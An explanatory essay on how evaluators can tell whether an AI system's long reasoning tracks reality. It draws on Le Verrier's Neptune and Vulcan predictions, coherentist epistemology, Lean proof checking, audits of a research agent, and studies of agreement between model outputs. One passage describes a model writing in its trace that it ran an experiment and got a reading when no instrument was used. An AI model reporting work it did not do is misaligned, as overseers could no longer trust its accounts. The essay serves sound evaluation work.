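# How to tell whether an AI system's long reasoning tracks reality

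## When reasoning is consistent but wrong

Many AI systems work through a problem in writing before they answer it, sometimes for thousands of steps, and some also simulate the results of each action they could take. Such reasoning can reach true conclusions well before any experiment. It can also reach a false conclusion without any step contradicting another, and the written argument then looks much as it would if the conclusion were true. Scientists faced this problem long before computers, and the career of one nineteenth-century astronomer includes a clear example of each outcome.

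### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers had tracked Uranus for about sixty years, and its motion did not match the tables computed from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, took up the problem in 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, traces the argument through Le Verrier's own papers. Le Verrier first recomputed the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, which reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. He then rejected three proposed explanations: a resisting medium in space, a large unseen moon, and a comet. A fourth was that Newton's law failed at great distances, but he held that the law should be changed only after every other cause had been ruled out. The remaining explanation was an unknown planet beyond Uranus.

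On 31 August 1846 Urbain Le Verrier presented an orbit, a mass and a position for the planet now called Neptune, along with a remark meant to persuade readers that his theory was "the expression of the truth". Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, received a letter from him on 23 September and found the planet that night. It lay 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted longitude.

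Much of the rest of Le Verrier's prediction was wrong. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares the prediction with modern values. Le Verrier put the planet's mean distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, but it is 30 times. He put its mass at 36 Earth masses, but it is 17. Even the range he gave for the distance, 35.04 to 37.90, excludes the true figure. In 1848 he explained why these errors had not spoiled the search. Nothing could have offset an error in direction, but he had made the planet both too distant and too heavy, so its pull was still roughly right. On the rounded figures above, his mass was too large by a factor of 2.1. Mass divided by the cube of the mean distance, which according to Laskar sets the size of the main disturbances, was too large by a factor of only about 1.2.

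Le Verrier later turned to Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, shifts slowly around the Sun, and he calculated that the known planets should move it by 526.7 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 he reported that the real motion was 38 arcseconds greater. With that correction, his calculations matched 21 observations of Mercury crossing the Sun's face between 1697 and 1848 to within a second, and most of them to within half a second. Making Venus a tenth heavier would also have explained the extra motion, but it would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis more than the observations allowed. So he inferred an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, or possibly a swarm of smaller bodies. The planet became known as Vulcan.

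For a while, observation seemed to support Le Verrier. In December 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to say that he had watched a body cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him closely, inspected his instruments and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences two days later. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) notes that Le Verrier admitted the reported object was too small to disturb Mercury as much as he needed, but continued to believe in Vulcan. He died in 1877 still convinced, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012). Vulcan does not exist, though Mercury's excess motion was real. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, accounts for it without an extra body, predicting an advance of 43 arcseconds per century.

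The arithmetic behind Vulcan contained no sign that the planet didn't exist. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a body of about three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would account for the extra motion of Mercury's perihelion. Le Verrier had been able to tell Galle where to point a telescope to find Neptune, but he couldn't work out where to look for Vulcan from Mercury's excess motion alone. That motion depends on the hidden planet only through its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the Sun, so a planet twice as far out with a quarter of the mass would produce the same 43 arcseconds. The figure also leaves open where on its orbit the planet is. A careful reader in 1860 might have seen this as a reason for doubt, but it concerns how easily a telescope could settle the matter, and the case for some hidden mass was about as tight as before.

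Vulcan was one of many such failures. Batygin and colleagues count Neptune as the only planet discovered from disturbed orbits within the solar system. Their long list of failures includes seven planets proposed by one man, W. H. Pickering, between 1909 and 1932. Another failure led to the discovery of Pluto. Percival Lowell had inferred a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses from small leftover irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found a moving object near the expected place, and astronomers at first took it for Planet X. But Pluto has about 0.002 Earth masses, far too little to move Uranus, and the irregularities disappeared once data from the Voyager 2 probe led astronomers to correct Neptune's mass by 0.5%. Finding an object where a theory predicts one is strong evidence, but Lowell's planet and Lescarbault's spot both show that somebody still has to check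 that it is the predicted object.

### Three properties that can come apart

Reasoning is internally consistent when none of its steps contradict each other or its assumptions. The arguments for Neptune and Vulcan were both consistent to a standard few people could have matched.

A theory can be consistent and also predict familiar cases accurately without being true. Before the Vulcan episode, Le Verrier used a purely Newtonian account of Mercury to predict when the planet would cross the Sun on 8 May 1845. His prediction was off by 18 seconds, while the standard Berlin tables were off by 77. The 38 arcseconds he added in 1859 are an even clearer example, because this number fitted every recorded crossing but had no causal explanation.

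The Vulcan hypothesis did not correctly explain what produces the observations. An explanation can also be partly correct. Le Verrier was right that a planet was pulling on Uranus and right about its direction, but wrong about its orbit. The wrong orbit did little harm for the years he had data on; he claimed in 1848 that it placed Neptune to within seven and a half degrees over eight decades. Outside those years it would have failed badly. His planet took 217 years to circle the Sun and the real one takes about 165, so on average motion alone the two drift apart by some 50 degrees in a century. When a theory predicts well but its explanation is wrong, the error usually becomes visible only when someone applies the theory to a case unlike those used to develop it.

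### The same problem in an AI system

A commuter driving to catch a train can illustrate the terms AI researchers use for the parts of such reasoning. Her *world model* is her representation of how things work, including her belief that the bridge clogs after eight and clears by nine. She uses it to predict what will follow from a situation or an action. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose her next action from what she sees, such as leaving the main road when brake lights appear ahead. A *rollout* is a series of predictions in which each is the starting point for the next. She makes one when she works out in her head that she will reach the bridge at 8:10, therefore the ring road at 8:25, and therefore the platform at 8:40.

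Suppose she writes all this on an envelope, along with the traffic report she looked up before leaving. Her notes correspond to a *reasoning trace*, the text an AI model writes while working towards an answer, including its calls to outside tools and their results. The station clock is an *external check*, because her planning has no effect on the time it shows. She has good *calibration* if she caught the train on about 80% of the mornings when she put her chances at 80%. Formulas for scoring calibration need many cases. Le Verrier's limits on Neptune's distance missed the true value, but one miss is weak evidence of how often his limits would have held.

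*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an agent's ordinary situation as a loop. The agent has a belief about the state of a world it cannot fully see. It acts, the world changes by its own rules, and the agent receives a partial observation and revises its belief. In a rollout, the model's own prediction replaces the observation, so the loop can run indefinitely without outside input. A chain of reasoning or a world model is *untethered* when no external check has corrected its conclusions. Untethered reasoning can still be correct, as Le Verrier's prediction of a new planet was before Galle observed it.

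The risk is worth accepting because experiments are slow and expensive. The Physical Intelligence Team traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on the model, which spares them much slow trial and error. The hunt for Neptune shows how much time calculation can save. James Challis, in Cambridge, swept a wide stretch of sky in the summer of 1846 and recorded the planet on 12 August, but he failed to recognise it because he had not yet compared his observations from different nights. Galle searched near the calculated position and found the planet in one evening, partly thanks to an excellent new star chart.

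Suppose a chemist has a thousand candidate compounds, and each takes a week to test. Testing them all would take about 19 years. A model that can rule out 990 of them by reasoning alone cuts the work to ten weeks. But if the model wrongly rules out the one compound that works, the chemist won't test it, so no experiment will reveal the mistake.

An evaluator therefore cannot reject every argument of Le Verrier's type, since that would have meant rejecting Neptune, or accept every one, since that would have meant accepting planets that do not exist. The surface of the argument is little help either, because both of Le Verrier's calculations used the same law and techniques to explain the same kind of tiny leftover errors, and he was equally sure of both. Nor does length show whether the argument is right. The Neptune manuscripts run to about 1,300 pages, but the planet would have been just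 as real if Le Verrier had found a shorter route.

These signs are weaker still with an AI system. A human scientist's 1,300 careful pages are at least evidence of effort, but a language model easily produces fluent text on any subject. Its statement that it is 95% sure is just more text until someone compares many such statements with what happened. Video simulations raise the same difficulty. The Physical Intelligence Team points out that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator if it loses track of things out of view or gets cause and effect wrong. The team adds that a model can also track the right hidden state but draw it badly.

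### The isolation objection

Philosophers have raised a general form of this worry about coherentism, the view that a belief is justified when it fits with the rest of a person's beliefs, much as several witnesses who agree may be convincing when each alone would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard complaint, the isolation objection, which is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why a coherent set of them should be any guide to the world outside. A related objection is that any coherent system has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. Bertrand Russell made a similar point in *The Analysis of Mind* against those who defined truth itself as coherence, writing that a consistent fairy tale, however elaborate, is different from truth.

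Mercury's orbit is a real case of rival systems that fit the same observation. A hypothetical planet, Vulcan, could explain the excess motion, and so could a swarm of small bodies. In principle, a slightly different law of gravity could too, and *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) recounts that Hall and Newcomb tried this in the 1890s.

Most coherentists reply that observations are among the beliefs that have to fit together. The best-known version of this reply is Laurence BonJour's, from 1985. He called a belief cognitively spontaneous if a person has it without inferring it, as when she looks out of the window and finds herself believing that it is raining. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* explains, he held that such beliefs can be justified within the system by the further belief that spontaneous beliefs of that kind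 tend to be true. He also required any system of justified beliefs about the world to include the belief that a reasonable variety of its spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true. A fairy tale should soon conflict with observations, because its author can't control what she will observe next.

The reply has some force. Further observations counted against a heavier Venus, and decades of failed searches gradually weakened the case for Vulcan. But requiring beliefs to fit observations is a weaker test than it seems. Le Verrier's beliefs about Mercury included 21 careful observations spread over a century and a half, and were consistent with all of them. Including observations rules out some rival explanations, but sometimes several remain.

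BonJour himself came to think his theory had a deeper fault. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he concedes that it can secure only "a semblance of empirical input". Under the theory, one can check only whether a system contains the belief that spontaneous beliefs occur and are reliable, and a made-up system can contain that belief too. He had once answered that a made-up system would not stay coherent once somebody tried to live by it. But to know that somebody had tried, and with what result, a person needs some awareness of her own beliefs that does not rest on coherence, which a strict coherentist cannot assume. He still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component. Few would disagree, since a contradiction is a sure sign of error somewhere. It is still unclear how strongly agreement among beliefs supports their truth when there is no contradiction,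 and probability theorists have since obtained some discouraging results on this question.

An evaluator can observe BonJour's distinction in an AI system's reasoning trace. A model can write that it ran the experiment and got a reading of 4.2, and the sentence will cohere with the rest of the trace even if no instrument was switched on. A reading of 4.2 in the instrument's own log, which the model could not edit, is input from the world.

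## Deciding what could show a claim to be false

Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction, distance and mass. Galle's observation confirmed the direction but did not test the other two figures, which were wrong. Anyone who asked only whether "the Neptune prediction" had succeeded would have accepted all three.

AI output raises the same problem on a larger scale. Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, is a *research agent*, an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs analyses and reports conclusions with little human direction. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs that start from a dataset and a broad objective and last up to 12 hours. An average report has three or four discovery narratives of 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. These include claims about what a published paper found, patterns in the data, and causes.

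An evaluator should therefore split the output into claims that could each be false independently of the others, and give each claim the strongest external check available. The strongest check is the most *severe test*, one the claim would probably fail if it were false. Galle's search was severe because a small patch of sky chosen at random almost never contains an unknown planet. The options, roughly from most to least conclusive, are formal proof, running code, measurement or experiment, and waiting for a forecast to resolve. Some claims allow none of these checks, so an evaluator can only use substitutes.

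### Mathematical proof

Mathematics is the clearest case of long reasoning that succeeds without experiment. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as a continuous material. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) settled the question with a flow that breaks down. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward, stretching and narrowing, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, though its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof without measuring any fluid, exchanging 2.7 million messages over 88 hours.

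No human referee could have followed all those messages, but none had to, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours writing the result in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof is and however persuasively it is written.

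The kernel's result is close to certain, but it shows only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026). Even that depends on running the check properly. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let one command report success when the kernel had not verified the result, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of it. On the forum Lean Zulip (2025), Jason Rute described a proposal for standard files that would make it easy to reject a submission that does not compile, changes the theorem or assumes extra axioms.

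Finding a hard proof can be expensive. OpenAI representatives estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. But once the Lean file exists, anyone can rerun the check.

The theorem also changes little about what we should expect of real fluids. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations fail to describe one at the blowup. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that a proof either way would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because practitioners already know from experience where their simulations work.

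The exact wording of a claim matters too. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two known as C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid. Shortening this result to "the equations can blow up" suggests that this can happen without an outside force, which the result does not show. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the unforced case in November with heavy use of AI, and that their proof also has a Lean version.

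### Checking that the formal statement is the intended one

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal theorem says what the mathematician meant, so somebody has to compare the theorem, and every definition it uses, with the original claim. Small slips can change its meaning. For example, Lean gives a value even to expressions that textbooks leave undefined. Two divided by zero is zero, and so is two minus three if the numbers are natural numbers. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may be false, or true for a trivial reason. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

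This has already produced a misleading success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, resolved Problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. The formal version of the problem was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and the mistake was noticed only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Their own audit covered five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems counting overlapping versions. Automatic checkers found 398 defects that a computer could certify, such as statements with a counterexample. Half of these were of one type in one collection, ProverBench, where the files assumed axioms that a solver could cite. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often formal statements are wrong in general.

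Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, give a better idea of how often careful people get this wrong. Over ten months they wrote formal statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics, then reviewed every statement in depth. AI models then audited the results and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven, the theorem was false as published because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One inequality, for example, fails when a certain quantity equals 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The team corrected everything before release, and no one has found further errors in the formal statements since.

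An error rate of 22% after expert review is high enough that an evaluator should want a second, independent reading of any formal statement that matters. Sometimes there will be no formal statement. Browning and colleagues placed 74 of the 207 papers they considered in the two hardest of five categories, mostly because Lean's mathematical library still lacks the necessary definitions, and they formalised none of those 74.

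Checking a theorem also doesn't show that the argument accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to check this argument by putting it into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but the user's argument was still wrong.

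Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere both the bound and the method differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. A reasoning trace that ends in a checked theorem also needs review, because its earlier steps may contain errors that the final proof avoids.

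Counting checked results can mislead as well. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines a contribution to Prove2Me, a platform for building large Lean proofs out of smaller ones. Lean's kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none was a step toward the main target, which remained unproved.

A proof can show that something is true before anyone understands why. Tao's November post also lists an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge generated the proof with an internal AI model. It exists only as Lean code, and mathematicians are still working out its strategy.

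### Code and data

Claims about what a program does, or what pattern a dataset contains, are also fairly easy to test. Rerunning the agent's code takes minutes or hours of computer time and shows what the code does on the same inputs, but not what it does on other inputs or whether it calculates the thing the claim is about. Having someone else write the analysis from scratch is a more severe test, because the new version is unlikely to contain the same bug as the agent's.

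The Kosmos team ran such a test on 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the scientific literature, or interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in published work, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

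| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The low figure for synthesis is based on only 19 statements, with a standard 95% interval of about 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves, as representative ones. Still, the gap is large and fits their other observations. Evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims, and the team thinks it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. At the overall error rate, a report of 75 to 100 claims would contain roughly 15 to 20 false ones. These would be most concentrated among the interpretations, which are probably the part most readers want.

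The audit took expert labour, and Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. A successful reproduction also shows only that the pattern is in the data. In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose low body temperature had protected them from injury. It concluded that their brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. For the 15 most changed substances, its figures matched the original researchers' almost perfectly. But the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment. Ruling out new production requires tracking the flow over time, so rerunning the analysis could not have shown whether the conclusion was right.

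### Measurements and forecasts

A claim like that needs a new measurement, or existing data that the agent has not seen. Using existing data can be much cheaper. Kosmos found that, as mice age, a family of genes called flippases becomes less active in neurons in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. These genes help keep a certain molecule off the cell's outer surface, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to immune cells. Kosmos proposed that the ageing neurons display this signal and immune cells then remove them. The team found the same but smaller change in gene activity in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in human tissue.

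Those checks support the claim about gene activity. They did not include examining the surface of a neuron or observing an immune cell eating one, so the proposed cause remains a plausible guess. Researchers could test it directly by restoring flippase activity in some ageing mice and seeing whether more of their neurons survive. That could take months or years, and even a clear result might not apply to people. In general, a measurement establishes what happened under the conditions tested, and the work required can range from a glance at a thermometer to a decade-long clinical trial.

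Often the only way to check a claim about the future is to wait. A forecast is easy to record if it names an event, a date and the source that will settle it. Without those details, it may be impossible to refute. In his post of 3 September, Tao called a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem "an increasingly realistic scenario". OpenAI published such a solution five days later. His remark looks very good in hindsight, but he gave no date or probability, so ten more years without a solution would not have shown it to be wrong. Adding a probability makes a forecast more informative, though evaluators then need to score many forecasts together. An event can also happen for reasons quite different from those the forecaster gave.

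### Claims with no outcome within reach

Some claims have no check of this kind. They may concern the distant future, what would have happened if someone had acted differently, or how best to define a concept. In the same post, Tao worried that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He may well be right, but nobody can observe how the field would have developed if mathematicians had solved the problem more slowly.

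One substitute is to test related claims. If Tao is right, mathematicians should draw fewer new methods from the AI proof than they drew from earlier solutions to comparable problems, and someone could count those methods in a few years. But a claim may be false even when closely related claims pass their tests. Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, then used very similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

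Expert review is quicker, and experts often notice a missing consideration or a known counterexample. But they may share the author's blind spots. Browning and colleagues' reviewers missed errors in 11 statements even though they could compare each statement with a published theorem. If a question can never be settled, reviewers also never learn how often they are wrong, so their agreement deserves less weight than it would in a field where their judgements are regularly tested.

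An evaluator can also ask the agent to state the assumptions its conclusion depends on. For example, "this policy will benefit people in 2150" would become "if population keeps growing and no cheaper technology appears, this policy will benefit people in 2150". Readers can then examine the inference and the assumptions separately, and some of the assumptions may be testable now. Mathematical theorems are conditional in the same way, because they hold given their axioms and hypotheses. But authors list only the assumptions they notice. Seven of the 50 *Annals* theorems lacked a needed hypothesis, even though mathematicians routinely state their hypotheses. An essay about the next century probably leaves out far more.

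### Splitting a paragraph into claims

Suppose a water company asks an agent why its pumps keep failing, and the answer includes this invented paragraph:

> Pumps on grease B failed 31% less often than pumps on grease A in the 2019–2025 maintenance records. Grease B protects the bearings by keeping water out. If the company moves all 400 pumps to grease B by January, it will record fewer than 20 failures in 2027. If it had switched in 2019, the 2022 flood would not have shut the eastern station.

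The four sentences read as one argument, but each needs a different check.

| Claim | Strongest check within reach | Time and cost | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pumps on grease B failed 31% less often | An analyst who has not seen the agent's code repeats the calculation from the original records | About a day | Whether the grease made the difference, since the company may have put grease B in its newer pumps |
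| Grease B works by keeping water out | Run matched pumps on each grease, some dry and some under spray, then open the bearings | Months, and some ruined pumps | Whether the result holds over years of ordinary use |
| Fewer than 20 failures in 2027 after a switch | Count the failures in the company's log in January 2028 | Almost free, but a wait of more than a year | Whether the grease was the reason |
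| An earlier switch would have kept the station open in 2022 | No direct check. Submerge pumps on each grease in a tank, and ask the engineers who repaired the station whether the bearings failed first | Weeks | What would actually have happened in the flood |

The forecast can't be checked if the company keeps grease A. Before switching, the company should decide what counts as a failure, because otherwise a manager who wants the change to look successful could record some breakdowns as routine maintenance.

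## What agreement and consistency can show

The water company can't count its 2027 pump failures until January 2028, but it can check the agent's answers for consistency now. It can ask for the same forecast twenty times, ask about related events, or put the question to another developer's model. These checks take minutes. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong whatever happens in 2027, but answers that agree may all be right or all contain the same mistake.

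### Four checks that need no outcome

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. The simplest check is to sample many answers and measure *self-consistency*, the share that match the most common one. A low share means the model has no settled answer. This check detects errors that change from run to run.

Counting matches is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. *Semantic entropy* therefore measures the spread over meanings. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, a program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates

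H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more groups.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, illustrate this with the question of where Charles Babbage was born. Of seven sampled answers, five mean Cambridge and two mean London, which gives an entropy of 0.86 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. The high value is a useful warning, because Babbage was most likely born in London. But if all seven answers had been Cambridge, the entropy would have been zero and the answer just as wrong. *HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, which overstates what it shows. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents the method more narrowly, as a way to detect confabulations (statements the model makes up). Invented details tend to change between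 samples, while a misconception the model learned in training can recur in every sample.

Asking logically related questions can expose a problem even when the agent gives the same answer to each one every time. If it always gives a 70% chance of fewer than 20 pump failures and a 50% chance of 20 or more, its probabilities add up to 120%.

Asking several different models the same question reveals mistakes that only one of them makes. Engineers similarly train several learned simulators and look for predictions on which the simulators disagree.

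When answers conflict, none of these checks shows which one is wrong. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, recall that in 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, contradicting relativity. A faulty fibre-optic connection had caused a false measurement. Mercury's orbit also contradicted the theory accepted at the time, but in that case the measurement was right.

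### How much five matching answers are worth

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all five answers are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If all five agree, the shared answer is therefore right with probability 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.0024), or 0.986.

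Now suppose all five answers depend on one source of error, such as a mistaken textbook in the training data. They then always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.70.

In an intermediate case, the answers share a source half the time and are independent the other half. The chance that they agree and are right is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168, or 0.434. The chance that they agree and are wrong is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0024, or 0.151. When the answers agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.434 / 0.585, or about 0.74.

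| How often the five answers share one source of error | Probability that a unanimous answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.986 |
| One time in ten | 0.87 |
| Half the time | 0.74 |
| Always | 0.70 |

Sharing a source half the time removes most of the benefit because answers with a shared source always match, while independent answers all match only 17% of the time. Seeing five matching answers therefore raises the chance that they share a source from 50% to 85%.

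Taking more samples doesn't fix this. In the half-and-half case, a unanimous answer is most reliable with three samples, at 0.76. With twenty, its reliability falls back to 0.70, because twenty independent answers would almost never all agree.

### Repeated answers from one model

Repeated samples from one model share its training data, its weights and usually the exact wording of the question, so we should expect them to share many errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how much this matters. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options each.

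In 77% of its GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, which random variation between runs can't easily explain.

These figures describe older models, and the main GPT-4.1 runs did not ask for written reasoning before the answer. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned in writing, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% when it did not. In a smaller test on 48 questions, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. Some of the GPQA questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct. So 48% is a poor estimate for a current model, but it shows how weak high agreement can be as evidence that an answer is correct.

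Agreement was more informative on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which would be 1 if the questions with more agreement were always the ones the model got right. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. This is probably because AIME questions have many possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes rarely match, whereas any two mistakes on a yes-or-no question are the same. An evaluator can therefore learn more from agreement by asking the agent how many pumps will fail than by asking whether the number will be below 20.

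Changing how a question is presented can also reveal an error that repeating it would miss. Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty repeats in the original order would all have had that bias.

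Self-consistency can still save money. In Ding's simulation, stopping as soon as a consensus formed cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors.

### Answers from different models

Answers from a second model aren't fully independent evidence either, because developers train on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though according to the paper they had no known public link.

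Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. If the first model also misses every false claim that the second misses, 5% will get past both. Knowing each model's error rate therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how often both will miss the same false claim.

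One study tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, with written reasoning switched off. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On a set of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

Pairing models from different developers helped less than people usually assume. The comparison used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was limited because lower correlation shrinks only one of the formula's two terms. A more accurate second model may be a better choice than one from a different family.

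Adding more models also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Some shared errors can still be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of answers. Training a model to be consistent would remove the contradictions but could leave these consistent errors in place.

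### When coherence makes truth more likely

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that even fairly unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently, because false witnesses could have told so many other stories. Laurence BonJour later claimed that this works even if no witness has any credibility alone. That would have given coherentists a strong answer to the isolation objection.

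Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that BonJour's claim fails when two conditions hold. The reports must be independent, meaning that once we know the facts, one report doesn't help us predict another. Each report alone must also leave the probability of what it states unchanged. Agreement among such reports leaves that probability unchanged too. For example, answering a question by coin toss five times and getting "yes" each time is no evidence that the answer is yes. But if each independent report provides even a little support, two matching reports provide more support than one.

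Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that if a coherence ranking depends only on the probabilities of the claims, it cannot guarantee that a more coherent set of independent, partly reliable reports is more likely to be true. This holds even if the sources are equally reliable and the sets were equally likely to be true before anyone reported them.

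Their example compares two sets of three claims. In each set, the initial chance that all three claims are true is 5%.

| | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial chance that exactly one claim is false | 30% | 20% |
| Initial chance that exactly two are false | 10% | 70% |
| Initial chance that all three are false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true, if sources are ten times as likely to report a true claim as a false one | 61% | 65% |
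| Chance that all are true, if sources are only twice as likely to do so | 17% | 15% |

With reliable sources, the main danger is a single false report, which is more likely in set A. With unreliable sources, two false reports are also a serious possibility, and this lowers the probability of set B more. So whichever set we call more coherent will be less likely to be true than the other at one of these two levels of reliability.

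Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In it, two independent witnesses make the same statement. We are unsure how reliable they are and may revise our view after hearing them. The initial probability that they are reliable is fixed, but the initial probability of the statement can vary. Under these conditions, no measure of coherence that distinguishes between such cases can guarantee that higher coherence means a higher probability of truth.

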